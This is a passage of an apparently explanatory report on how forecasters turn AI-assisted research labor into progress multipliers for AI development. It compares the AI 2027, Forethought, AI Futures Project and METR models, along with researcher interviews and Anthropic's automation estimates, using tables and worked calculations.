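| 30% | 3 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1.33 | 1.25 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 30 |

The overall gain alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Even a study that measured the share and the speedup separately would describe people who each have a few agents helping them. Under full automation, labor depends on the number, speed and quality of the AI researchers, and none of these studies varied any of the three. The elasticity of 0.25 may not apply to full automation either, because it comes from software projects in which people still review and release the code.

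## From research labor to a progress multiplier

Forecasters need more than a correct labor multiplier to estimate how much faster AI improves. The AI 2027 forecast uses a progress multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as the number of weeks a company would need without AI assistance to match the software progress it makes in one week with AI. If five weeks of unaided work equal one week of assisted work, the multiplier is 5.

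The comparison is between two versions of the same company with the same total computing power, which barely grows. In the unaided version, no AI released after 2024 can help with the research itself, though the company can still run experiments on AI models and use them to generate training data. This version has the staff the company would have hired if AI had never automated any research, so replacing researchers with AI doesn't lower the baseline.

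Because both versions have the same chips, the multiplier already accounts for the chips used to run AI researchers. If AI researchers take a fifth of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, software progress falls by 11 percent at α = 0.5. Extra labor that would double progress on its own then gives a multiplier of only 1.8.

### Figures that resemble a progress multiplier

Gains in coding speed can overstate gains in research progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would write experiment code about 100 times faster, but they expect software to improve only 5 times faster because people would still choose the experiments and wait for them to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web reports that human code review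 has since become the constraint at the company.

A labor multiplier is closer, but it measures an input. With α at 0.5, doubling serial labor makes software progress 1.41 times as fast.

The share of research that AI leads also has to be converted into a multiplier. If AI completely takes over half the work and staff move to the rest without losing efficiency, each person has twice as much time for the remaining work, so labor doubles and software progress rises by a factor of 1.41. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to take over 75 percent of the work to double software progress and 90 percent to triple it.

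A multiplier is a rate, so it doesn't give the progress made over a year. If it starts the year at 1 and grows by the same percentage each month to reach 5 in December, the company makes about 2.5 years' worth of unaided progress. Unaided progress may itself be slowing. With Forethought's median values, four doublings of software roughly halve the pace a fixed staff can sustain, so a company with a multiplier of 5 would then improve its software only 2.5 times as fast as it did before those doublings.

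Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by first estimating how long people alone would need to reach the next milestone. They think people would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At a constant multiplier of 25, the same progress would take nine months. In their forecast, the multiplier rises to 250 along the way, which cuts the time to under four months.

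### From software progress to all progress

If software and added computing power each supply half of AI progress, and only software speeds up, the multiplier on all progress is

0.5 + 0.5 × software multiplier

A tenfold speedup in software therefore makes all progress 5.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland halve the software multiplier, which is close enough for large values but inaccurate for small ones. Halving a software multiplier of 1.5 gives 0.75, which would mean that AI assistance slowed progress. The correct figure is 1.25.

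The equal split is approximate. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold to 10-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models grows 4-fold to 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software supplies about 42 to 60 percent of the combined growth, so a tenfold software speedup makes total progress 4.8 to 6.4 times as fast. The formula also assumes that computing power keeps growing. With an equal split, a company that could get no more chips would have to double the pace of its software progress just to keep total progress at the old pace.

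The next table works backwards from the multiplier to the labor it requires, with α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and experiment compute unchanged.

| Software progress | All progress | Serial labor needed | Copies needed, at unchanged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 39 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 210 |
| 9 | 5 | 81 | 1,500 |

A claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress implies four times the serial labor if it refers to software progress and nine times if it refers to all progress.

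For early 2026, a labor multiplier of 1.2 to 1.5 gives a software multiplier of about 1.1 to 1.2, if each person in effect works that much faster. Total progress would then be 5 to 11 percent faster than without AI, a difference that nobody could detect from benchmark scores alone.

### Interviews with five researchers

Nobody can observe the multiplier of a fully automated laboratory, so forecasters have asked researchers to imagine one. The 2024 interviews that Forethought published used the full automation benchmark and assumed that compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate. Interviewers asked how long it would take to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress, and also asked about a large project the researcher had worked on. The table shows the answers as speedups.

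| Researcher | Own past project | 3 to 5 years of AI progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | – | – | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

Forethought summarizes the answers as ranging from 2 to 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the geometric mean of the answers, the usual average for ratios, at about 5. The researchers disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 to about 3 over a longer span, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. One interviewee thought the readily available advances would run out without more compute. Another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the invention of the transformer (the design behind current language models), within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labor would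 bring it much sooner.

The average also depends heavily on the researcher who answered 20. Without that answer, it would be about 3.5. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

The production function gives a software speedup of 15 for the same scenario, which makes all progress about 8 times as fast. This is above the interviewees' average but well within their range.

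### Adding up the sources of a speedup

The interviewers also asked how much each of several sources of efficiency would contribute. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each researcher's answers together, the geometric mean of the products was 14, almost three times the direct estimate.

Most of the excess seems to come from a few very large answers. Researcher 3 expected speedups of 2 to 5 from eliminating bugs, 2 to 4 from better design, 10 from smaller experiments and 10 to 100 from better allocation. Even the lowest values multiply to 400, but the researcher's direct estimate was 20. Researcher 5's answers multiply to only about 1.5, less than the direct estimates of 3 to 10. Some of the disagreement was about definitions. One interviewee wanted to count any experiment based on a misguided question as a bug, and fixing all of those would be worth far more than fixing coding errors.

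Multiplying the answers is questionable because most of them describe how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, not the whole project. The sources of speedup also overlap. Suppose half of a laboratory's machine time goes to runs that bugs will ruin. Either preventing the bugs or immediately stopping every ruined run would double the useful machine time, but doing both would still only double it.

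AI 2027 has the same problem on a larger scale. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply these factors:

- 1.5 to 3 from concentrating compute on the most valuable project. Today a team with all of the company's chips would leave many of them idle while it wrote code.
- 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments.
- 1.2 to 2 from wasting less compute on bugs and on runs that should have stopped.
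- 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments that test several things at once.
- 0.8 to 1 for the blind spots that copies of one model share.

The result is 5.8, which they lower to 5. The superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best human, and 30 times as fast and as numerous as the human staff. For this researcher, they multiply the 5 by seven more factors, including 2 to 8 for the better research taste that comes from having more researchers and 1.5 to 5 for the better taste of each one. This gives 417, with a 90 percent interval from 130 to 1,900.

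Kokotajlo and Lifland reject 417 as too high and forecast 25. If each of the seven extra factors were 1.5 times too large, their product would be about 17 times too large, which would account for the difference. They admit that this also casts some doubt on their value of 5 for the superhuman coder, since it comes from the same method.

### Where the forecast of 25 comes from

The forecast of 25 is based on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. One builds up the scenario in steps, starting with researchers who work 30 times faster but have the same chips. Each then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. A small poll of AI safety researchers suggested that someone with a tenth of the compute would work at 60 percent of the normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because research at leading companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22 percent for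 a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22 percent is about 7. They then multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and reduced the result to account for the loss of diversity.

The speedups of 7 and 3 imply an α of about 0.57 and a λ of about 0.56, close to Forethought's values of 0.5 and 0.6. The method therefore amounts to almost the same production function, with quality added. The result is sensitive to the adjusted poll answer. With the original answer of 60 percent, the speedup from faster thinking would be 14 instead of 7, and the final multiplier would be around 50.

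The other method starts from the interviewees' average of 5, doubles it to convert overall progress into software progress, and multiplies by the same 2.5 for quality. The close agreement between the two methods surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same guess about quality and only the first includes a penalty for lost diversity. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, who would be as varied as the original staff, whereas superhuman researchers would mostly be copies of one model. Applying the middle value of the diversity penalty, about one half, to the second method would lower its result from 24 to about 12.

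A range of 10 to 50 therefore seems more reasonable than a point estimate of 25. Direct guesses are not necessarily better than itemized ones, because people may simply find very large numbers implausible.

### Estimates for AI companies today

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic says in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

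This comparison differs from METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company's pace can double in a year because it has many more chips, even without help from AI. In the past, growth in staff and chips has mostly just kept progress steady as ideas got harder to find. A doubling therefore suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from AI.

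Anthropic's conclusion is hard to check from outside. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. Under the production function, four times the serial labor would double software progress, so Anthropic either discounts its employees' answers or thinks labor matters less than the function implies. Discounting the answers seems wise, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the company's February risk report, also objects to relying on staff surveys. It adds that Anthropic's argument overlooks that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

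Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows a much larger change. Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work, meaning it does large parts of a task under close human direction. The company bases the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

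The index can rise sharply without a similar rise in the pace of progress, because it places tasks in a few broad levels and a modestly better model can move many tasks across a boundary within months. Even if Claude's 26 percent needed no human time, the resulting 1.35-fold rise in labor would make software progress only 1.16 times as fast.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or compute. The answer depends on how quickly research effort rises as AI improves, not on the current multiplier. A laboratory with a multiplier of 1.3 could accelerate if each better model raised it enough, while one with a constant multiplier of 5 would eventually slow down as ideas got harder to find.

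They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that 1 percent better algorithms raise a model's score by 0.065 points, and that 1 percent more research effort eventually supports 1 percent better algorithms. If one more point raised research effort by 15 percent, then 0.065 points would raise it by about 1 percent, just enough to repeat the cycle. Above 15 percent per point, acceleration would sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach this threshold, Anthropic would have had to get 15 percent more research done by switching to Opus 4.8.

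The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Even if the whole fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came after that release, it would average 9 percent per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A twofold gain would average only 4 percent per point.

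Their conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends on uncertain inputs, though. They assume that algorithms and research effort both triple each year. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent implied by the staff survey. But the threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on how much of any company's research spending goes to running AI for research.

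An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had multiplied productivity by 1.3 after the first 12 points and by 2 after all 16. The last four points would then have added about 11 percent each, almost three times the average. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

### Temporary speedups

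A high multiplier may last only a few weeks. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others. For instance, if the low-level programs on a company's chips already reach 50 percent of the hardware's maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency.

Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, and in one month AI doubles it on top of that normal progress. During that month, software improves more than 8 times as fast as usual. If AI then finds nothing more, the multiplier falls back to 1, and the average for the year is about 1.6. A company that reported only its best month would greatly exaggerate AI's effect, while the annual average would not show that the gain had already ended.

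A speedup can also be limited to narrow abilities. AI systems may get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that lacks such a check. The multiplier for software progress would then overstate how fast AI was becoming useful for work that is hard to check.

To extend a multiplier into the future, a forecaster also needs to know which input produced it. A laboratory could double its software progress with four times the serial speed, ten times the copies or research taste twice as good. If it then gets enough chips to run ten times as many copies as it does now, progress in the production function doubles again in all three cases. But if the laboratory has useful work for only ten times its original number of researchers, the extra copies add nothing in the second case, because it already runs that many.

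Very high multipliers are no longer a meaningful comparison with unaided people. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI may eventually make discoveries that people could never make, however long they worked. The multiplier for those discoveries would be infinite, so an average across all research would have little meaning.

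## How the conversion assumptions change forecasts

Forecasters can agree on the number, speed and capability of a company's AI researchers and still disagree widely about how much those researchers would speed up AI progress. Greenblatt and Lifland approach this question by comparing three imagined companies rather than using a formula. Each company has the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100s running for a year.

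| Company | Researchers | Quality | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800 | None better than the median researcher at a leading AI company | One week |
| Ordinary | 4,000 | The usual mix | One year |
| Automated | 200,000 | All about as good as the best human | 50 years |

The automated company represents AI researchers who fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything the slow company achieves. The step from the ordinary company to the automated one is at least as large as the step from the slow company to the ordinary one, so he infers that the automated company's algorithms would improve at least 10 times as fast as the ordinary company's. His best guess is about 20 times.

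### Whether the two steps are symmetric

Greenblatt defends the comparison by imagining aliens who have as much compute as people do, but who think 50 times more slowly and have no researchers better than the human median. An ordinary human company would look to them much as the automated company looks to people. If the slow company really is as handicapped as it seems, the aliens would be wrong to argue that compute already limits research so much that faster and better researchers would hardly help. People who make this argument today could be making the same mistake. To rule that out, they would need experiments or a detailed understanding of AI research showing that the returns to better labor fall off just above the human level.

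One objection is that AI companies have organized their research around today's ratio of labor to compute. A company that spends its money well gains about as much from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of chips, and the other two companies both upset that balance. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where having a hundredth of the water would shrink the harvest greatly, but having a hundred times the water on the same land would increase it only a little.

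A small change to the production function can change these estimates substantially. With α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and no difference in quality, the simple formula implies that the slow company achieves an eleventh as much as the ordinary one and the automated company 23 times as much. If labor and compute are slightly harder to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.87 instead of 1, the slow company achieves an eighteenth as much and the automated one only 11 times as much. It is therefore consistent to believe that the slow company would achieve very little and that automation would bring only a modest gain.

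Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 2025. Research kept working throughout, so it doesn't seem to depend on a narrow range of ratios of compute to labor. He adds that companies can't buy much faster or better employees at any price, so they didn't freely choose the present quality and speed of labor. The reply is fairly convincing, because even if the number of researchers grew 100-fold in that period, compute per researcher still grew 100,000-fold, and 2,500 times as much thinking would only return the ratio to an earlier level. But researchers trained much smaller models then. If the important experiments now have to be near the size of the largest models, the earlier ratio is less relevant.

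Two other differences make the slow company look worse than it should. Researchers who have only a week spend much of it getting started, so Greenblatt suggests giving them two weeks, which narrows the formula's gap from 11-fold to 8-fold. The slow company also loses its best researchers, while the automated company keeps them and improves everyone else. If a few excellent people set the direction for the rest, losing them would slow research more than having thousands of them would speed it up.

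### The automated company in the simple formula

The next table applies the simple production function to the step from the ordinary to the automated company. The figures are this report's calculations, not Greenblatt's. They assume the same experiment compute throughout and, unless otherwise noted, α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and equal quality.

| Assumption | Software progress, relative to the ordinary company |
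|---|---|
| Standard values | 23 |
| λ = 0.3 | 13 |
| α = 1/3 | 8 |
| α = 0.7 | 80 |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.87 | 11 |
| Research taste 3.7 times as good | 85 |

In the first row, 50 times the staff contributes a factor of 3.2, and 50 times the speed contributes a factor of 7.1. Halving λ changes only the staff factor. The labor exponent α applies to both factors, so varying it over a plausible range changes the result tenfold.

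The last row multiplies the first result by the whole gap between the best and median researchers. If the ordinary company already gets half of that advantage (on a log scale) from its best people, the figure falls from 85 to 44. Greenblatt's estimate of 20 implies a smaller gain from researcher quality. With his λ of 0.3 for large numbers of researchers, the formula gives 13, so better researchers would need to add only a factor of about 1.6 to reach 20.

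### Forecasting with everything converted into copies

Forethought's simulation starts at full automation and projects software progress from there, with compute held constant. The initial speedup is an input that ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. That median is lower than most of the estimates that informed it. Researchers' direct guesses implied 10, their itemized guesses 28, a calculation from the AI 2027 poll 21, and the production function 15. Forethought chose a lower value partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

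After full automation, the simulation treats every gain as more copies, so research labor grows in proportion to software. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that software alone compresses at least three years of total AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses at least ten. It also estimates a 40 percent chance that three years of progress takes four months or less.

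The table shows which inputs most affect these results. It applies Forethought's published equations, setting one input at a time to an end of its range and keeping the others at their medians. With all inputs at their medians, the first year brings 4.4 years of total progress. Eight doublings of software count as one year of total progress because Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress.

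| Input | Low value | Progress in first year | High value | Progress in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup | 2 | 1.1 years | 32 | 6.7 years |
| Doublings of software per doubling of research effort | 0.4 | 1.0 years | 3.6 | 11 years |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 3.4 years | 16 | 5.2 years |
| Exponent on parallel labor (λ × α) | 0.15 | 4.3 years | 0.6 | 4.5 years |

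The returns to research effort matter most. At their highest value, software reaches its assumed limit within the year.

The exponent on parallel labor, λ, matters more than it appears to in the simulation, because it also affects the initial speedup, which the simulation takes as given. With λ at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the production function's speedup for the full automation benchmark falls from 15 to 9. If the median initial speedup falls in proportion, from 8 to 4.8, the first year brings 2.7 years of progress instead of 4.4.

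The loss is larger if a lower λ also reduces the returns to research. Forethought keeps those returns separate from λ because past data mainly show the ratio between λ and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. On that view, a forecaster who lowers λ should also lower that rate. If the rate stays the same instead, halving λ halves the returns from 1.2 to 0.6, and the first year brings only 1.5 years of progress.

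Converting quality into copies has a similar effect. Without that conversion, but with Forethought's other reductions, the returns would be about 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.6, with the other inputs unchanged, the first year again brings about 1.5 years of progress. A forecaster could therefore accept Forethought's initial speedup and still expect the acceleration to fade quickly.

Forethought also ran a version of the simulation that starts before full automation, with the speedup rising gradually. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent. This increase also reflects higher assumed returns to research and more distant limits, which Forethought chose because software starts from an earlier point in this version.

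### Forecasting with research taste as a separate factor

The AI Futures Project's model covers the periods before and after full automation and lets compute grow. It adds human and AI labor on each coding task, then combines the tasks into total coding labor. Extra work on one task only slightly offsets too little work on another. The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labor to account for losses from parallel work, then combines the result with experiment compute to get experiment throughput. Multiplying throughput by taste gives research effort. Each unit of effort yields less software progress as ideas get harder to find.

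The model has no separate term for speed. The automated company has 50 times the staff working at 50 times the speed, or 2,500 times the labor, which the model converts to 50 times the serial labor by taking the square root. The simple formula gives the same company 523 times the serial labor. The developers say they want to think more about limits on serial speed, because the model assumes that experiment compute is what holds research back.

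Taste makes up for some of this difference. If labor and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of 0.87, 50 times the serial labor speeds up experiments about fivefold. Raising the company's average taste from 1.09 to 3.7 times the median brings the overall speedup in progress to about 18 times, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 20. Taste accounts for about two fifths of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

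After full automation, the result depends heavily on how fast taste improves. At the model's median settings, each doubling of effective compute makes AI taste about 19 percent better, but the next doubling takes 24 percent more research effort. Because the gain in taste is smaller than the added effort, each doubling of the speedup from AI takes about 20 percent longer than the one before, unless more compute or better coding helps. In 38 percent of simulations, taste improves fast enough for each doubling to take less time than the last, even without that help.

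These median settings are close to the point where progress would accelerate on taste alone. Taste improves by 19 percent per doubling of effective compute, and it would have to improve by a little over 24 percent. It would improve that fast if the best researchers got 5.3 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, instead of 3.7 times, and AI systems still moved through the range of human ability at the same pace. If the ratio is 3.25, as in the AI 2027 survey, each doubling takes about 33 percent longer than the last. Nobody has measured the ratio well enough to choose between 3.25 and 5.3.

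With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version of the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three. For his own estimates, he raised these to 30 and 60 percent, partly because companies with abundant labor might switch to kinds of research that need less compute. His other reasons included automated chip research and production, which the model leaves out.

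### Forecasting from the tasks left to people

METR's simpler model, which Kwa built in February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It has no number of copies, no thinking speed and no separate term for taste. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, and AI is always fast enough and numerous enough on the rest. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, effective labor is

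human labor ÷ (1 − f)

At 90 percent automation, people have ten times as much time for each remaining task. The model raises labor to a power of about 0.1 to 0.35, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. At 99 percent automation, the speedup is 1.6 to 5 times. The model never reaches full automation, so it can't represent the automated company directly. But with those exponents, 2,500 times the labor would make progress 2 to 15 times as fast, without adjusting for quality.

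The quality of AI systems matters only through the automated share, f, which rises with effective compute. Kwa assumes effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise f from 50 to 73 percent. This assumption and the rate at which ideas get harder to find affect the forecast most. The labor exponent has a modest effect, because compute also grows quickly and makes up for weak returns to labor. The median forecast for 99 percent automation is 2032.

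Leaving out copies and speed is reasonable while people still do an important part of the work, because running more agents can't speed up a task that no agent can do. But it makes the model less informative about what happens once AI can do all of the work.

A forecaster who works with tasks also has to assume how they combine, and this assumption can greatly change the estimate of research labor even when the gain in coding is known exactly. METR (2026) considers researchers who produce eight times as much code and no more of anything else. If coding takes half of their time and combines with their other work in Cobb-Douglas form, their output rises 2.8-fold (8^0.5). If the elasticity of substitution is instead 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software projects, their output rises only 1.26-fold.

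### Revisions during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026, mostly because of new evidence about how fast AI was improving. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's newer time horizon measurements. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

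In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two ways of estimating when coding becomes fully automated (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. They extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

This makes the way forecasters convert present-day productivity studies more important. Uplift minus 1 is 0.25 if engineers currently work 1.25 times as fast and 1 if they work twice as fast, a difference of two doublings. If that quantity doubled every six months, choosing the lower figure would delay the forecast by a year. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the doublings also get faster as full automation approaches, because the model assumes AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

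The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median was around 2030, according to Zvi's commentary on the new forecasts, *Quickly, There's No Time*. The biggest influence on the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

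This evidence is about the pace of progress rather than the number of AI researchers, but we can use the simple formula to work backwards to the labor that pace implies. If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes total progress 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8). If half of progress comes from software, software progress must then be about 2.5 times as fast, which requires about six times the serial labor at α = 0.5. METR would not have been surprised by a total pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI's share is still 80 percent, that range corresponds to 2 to 15 times the labor.

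Six times the labor is far more than studies of engineers found in early 2026, and more than the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's own staff reported. Agents improved quickly during the year, which could explain part of the difference, as could better research taste. With twice the serial labor, a company would need taste 1.75 times as good to reach the same pace, but tests of AI judgment show little sign of such an improvement. Labor may also matter more than the formula assumes, or METR's estimate may be too high. The November forecast therefore depends a good deal on an uncertain estimate for a single company.

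Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam disagrees more strongly. He argues that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict. His objection is about how capable AI systems are, so it would still apply if everyone agreed on how to convert capable systems into labor.

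### Where the forecasts disagree

The table compares the assumptions of the three models.

| | Forethought | AI Futures Project | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Raised to the power λ × α, or 0.3 at the median | Part of coding labor, which counts at about its square root | Assumed to be sufficient |
| Speed | Separate in one estimate of the initial speedup, then converted into copies | No separate term | Assumed to be sufficient |
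| Quality | Converted into copies | Taste multiplies experiment throughput | Raises the share of tasks automated |
| Compute | Constant | Growing | Growing |
| Most influential assumptions | Returns to research and initial speedup | Improvement of taste after full automation, and time horizon growth before it | Difficulty of finding ideas, and how fast capability leads to automation |

Much of the disagreement about what happens after full automation comes from how forecasters treat labor. Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that software progress will at first accelerate on fixed compute. The AI Futures Project gives a 38 percent chance that better taste alone would cause acceleration. The figures differ partly because Forethought also counts the extra copies that more efficient software allows, while the AI Futures figure excludes gains in coding labor.

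Disagreements about dates come more from other parts of the models than from the conversion assumptions. METR's Kwa found that changing the AI Futures Model's assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. No choice of λ or α in METR's simpler model has nearly as large an effect.

The median date for a superhuman coder moved back by about five years between the AI 2027 forecast and the first version of the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI assistance before that point. The earlier model had given partly automated research too large a speedup and had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Adding experiment compute as an input, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and new parameter estimates (mostly for time horizons)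 each accounted for about one more year.
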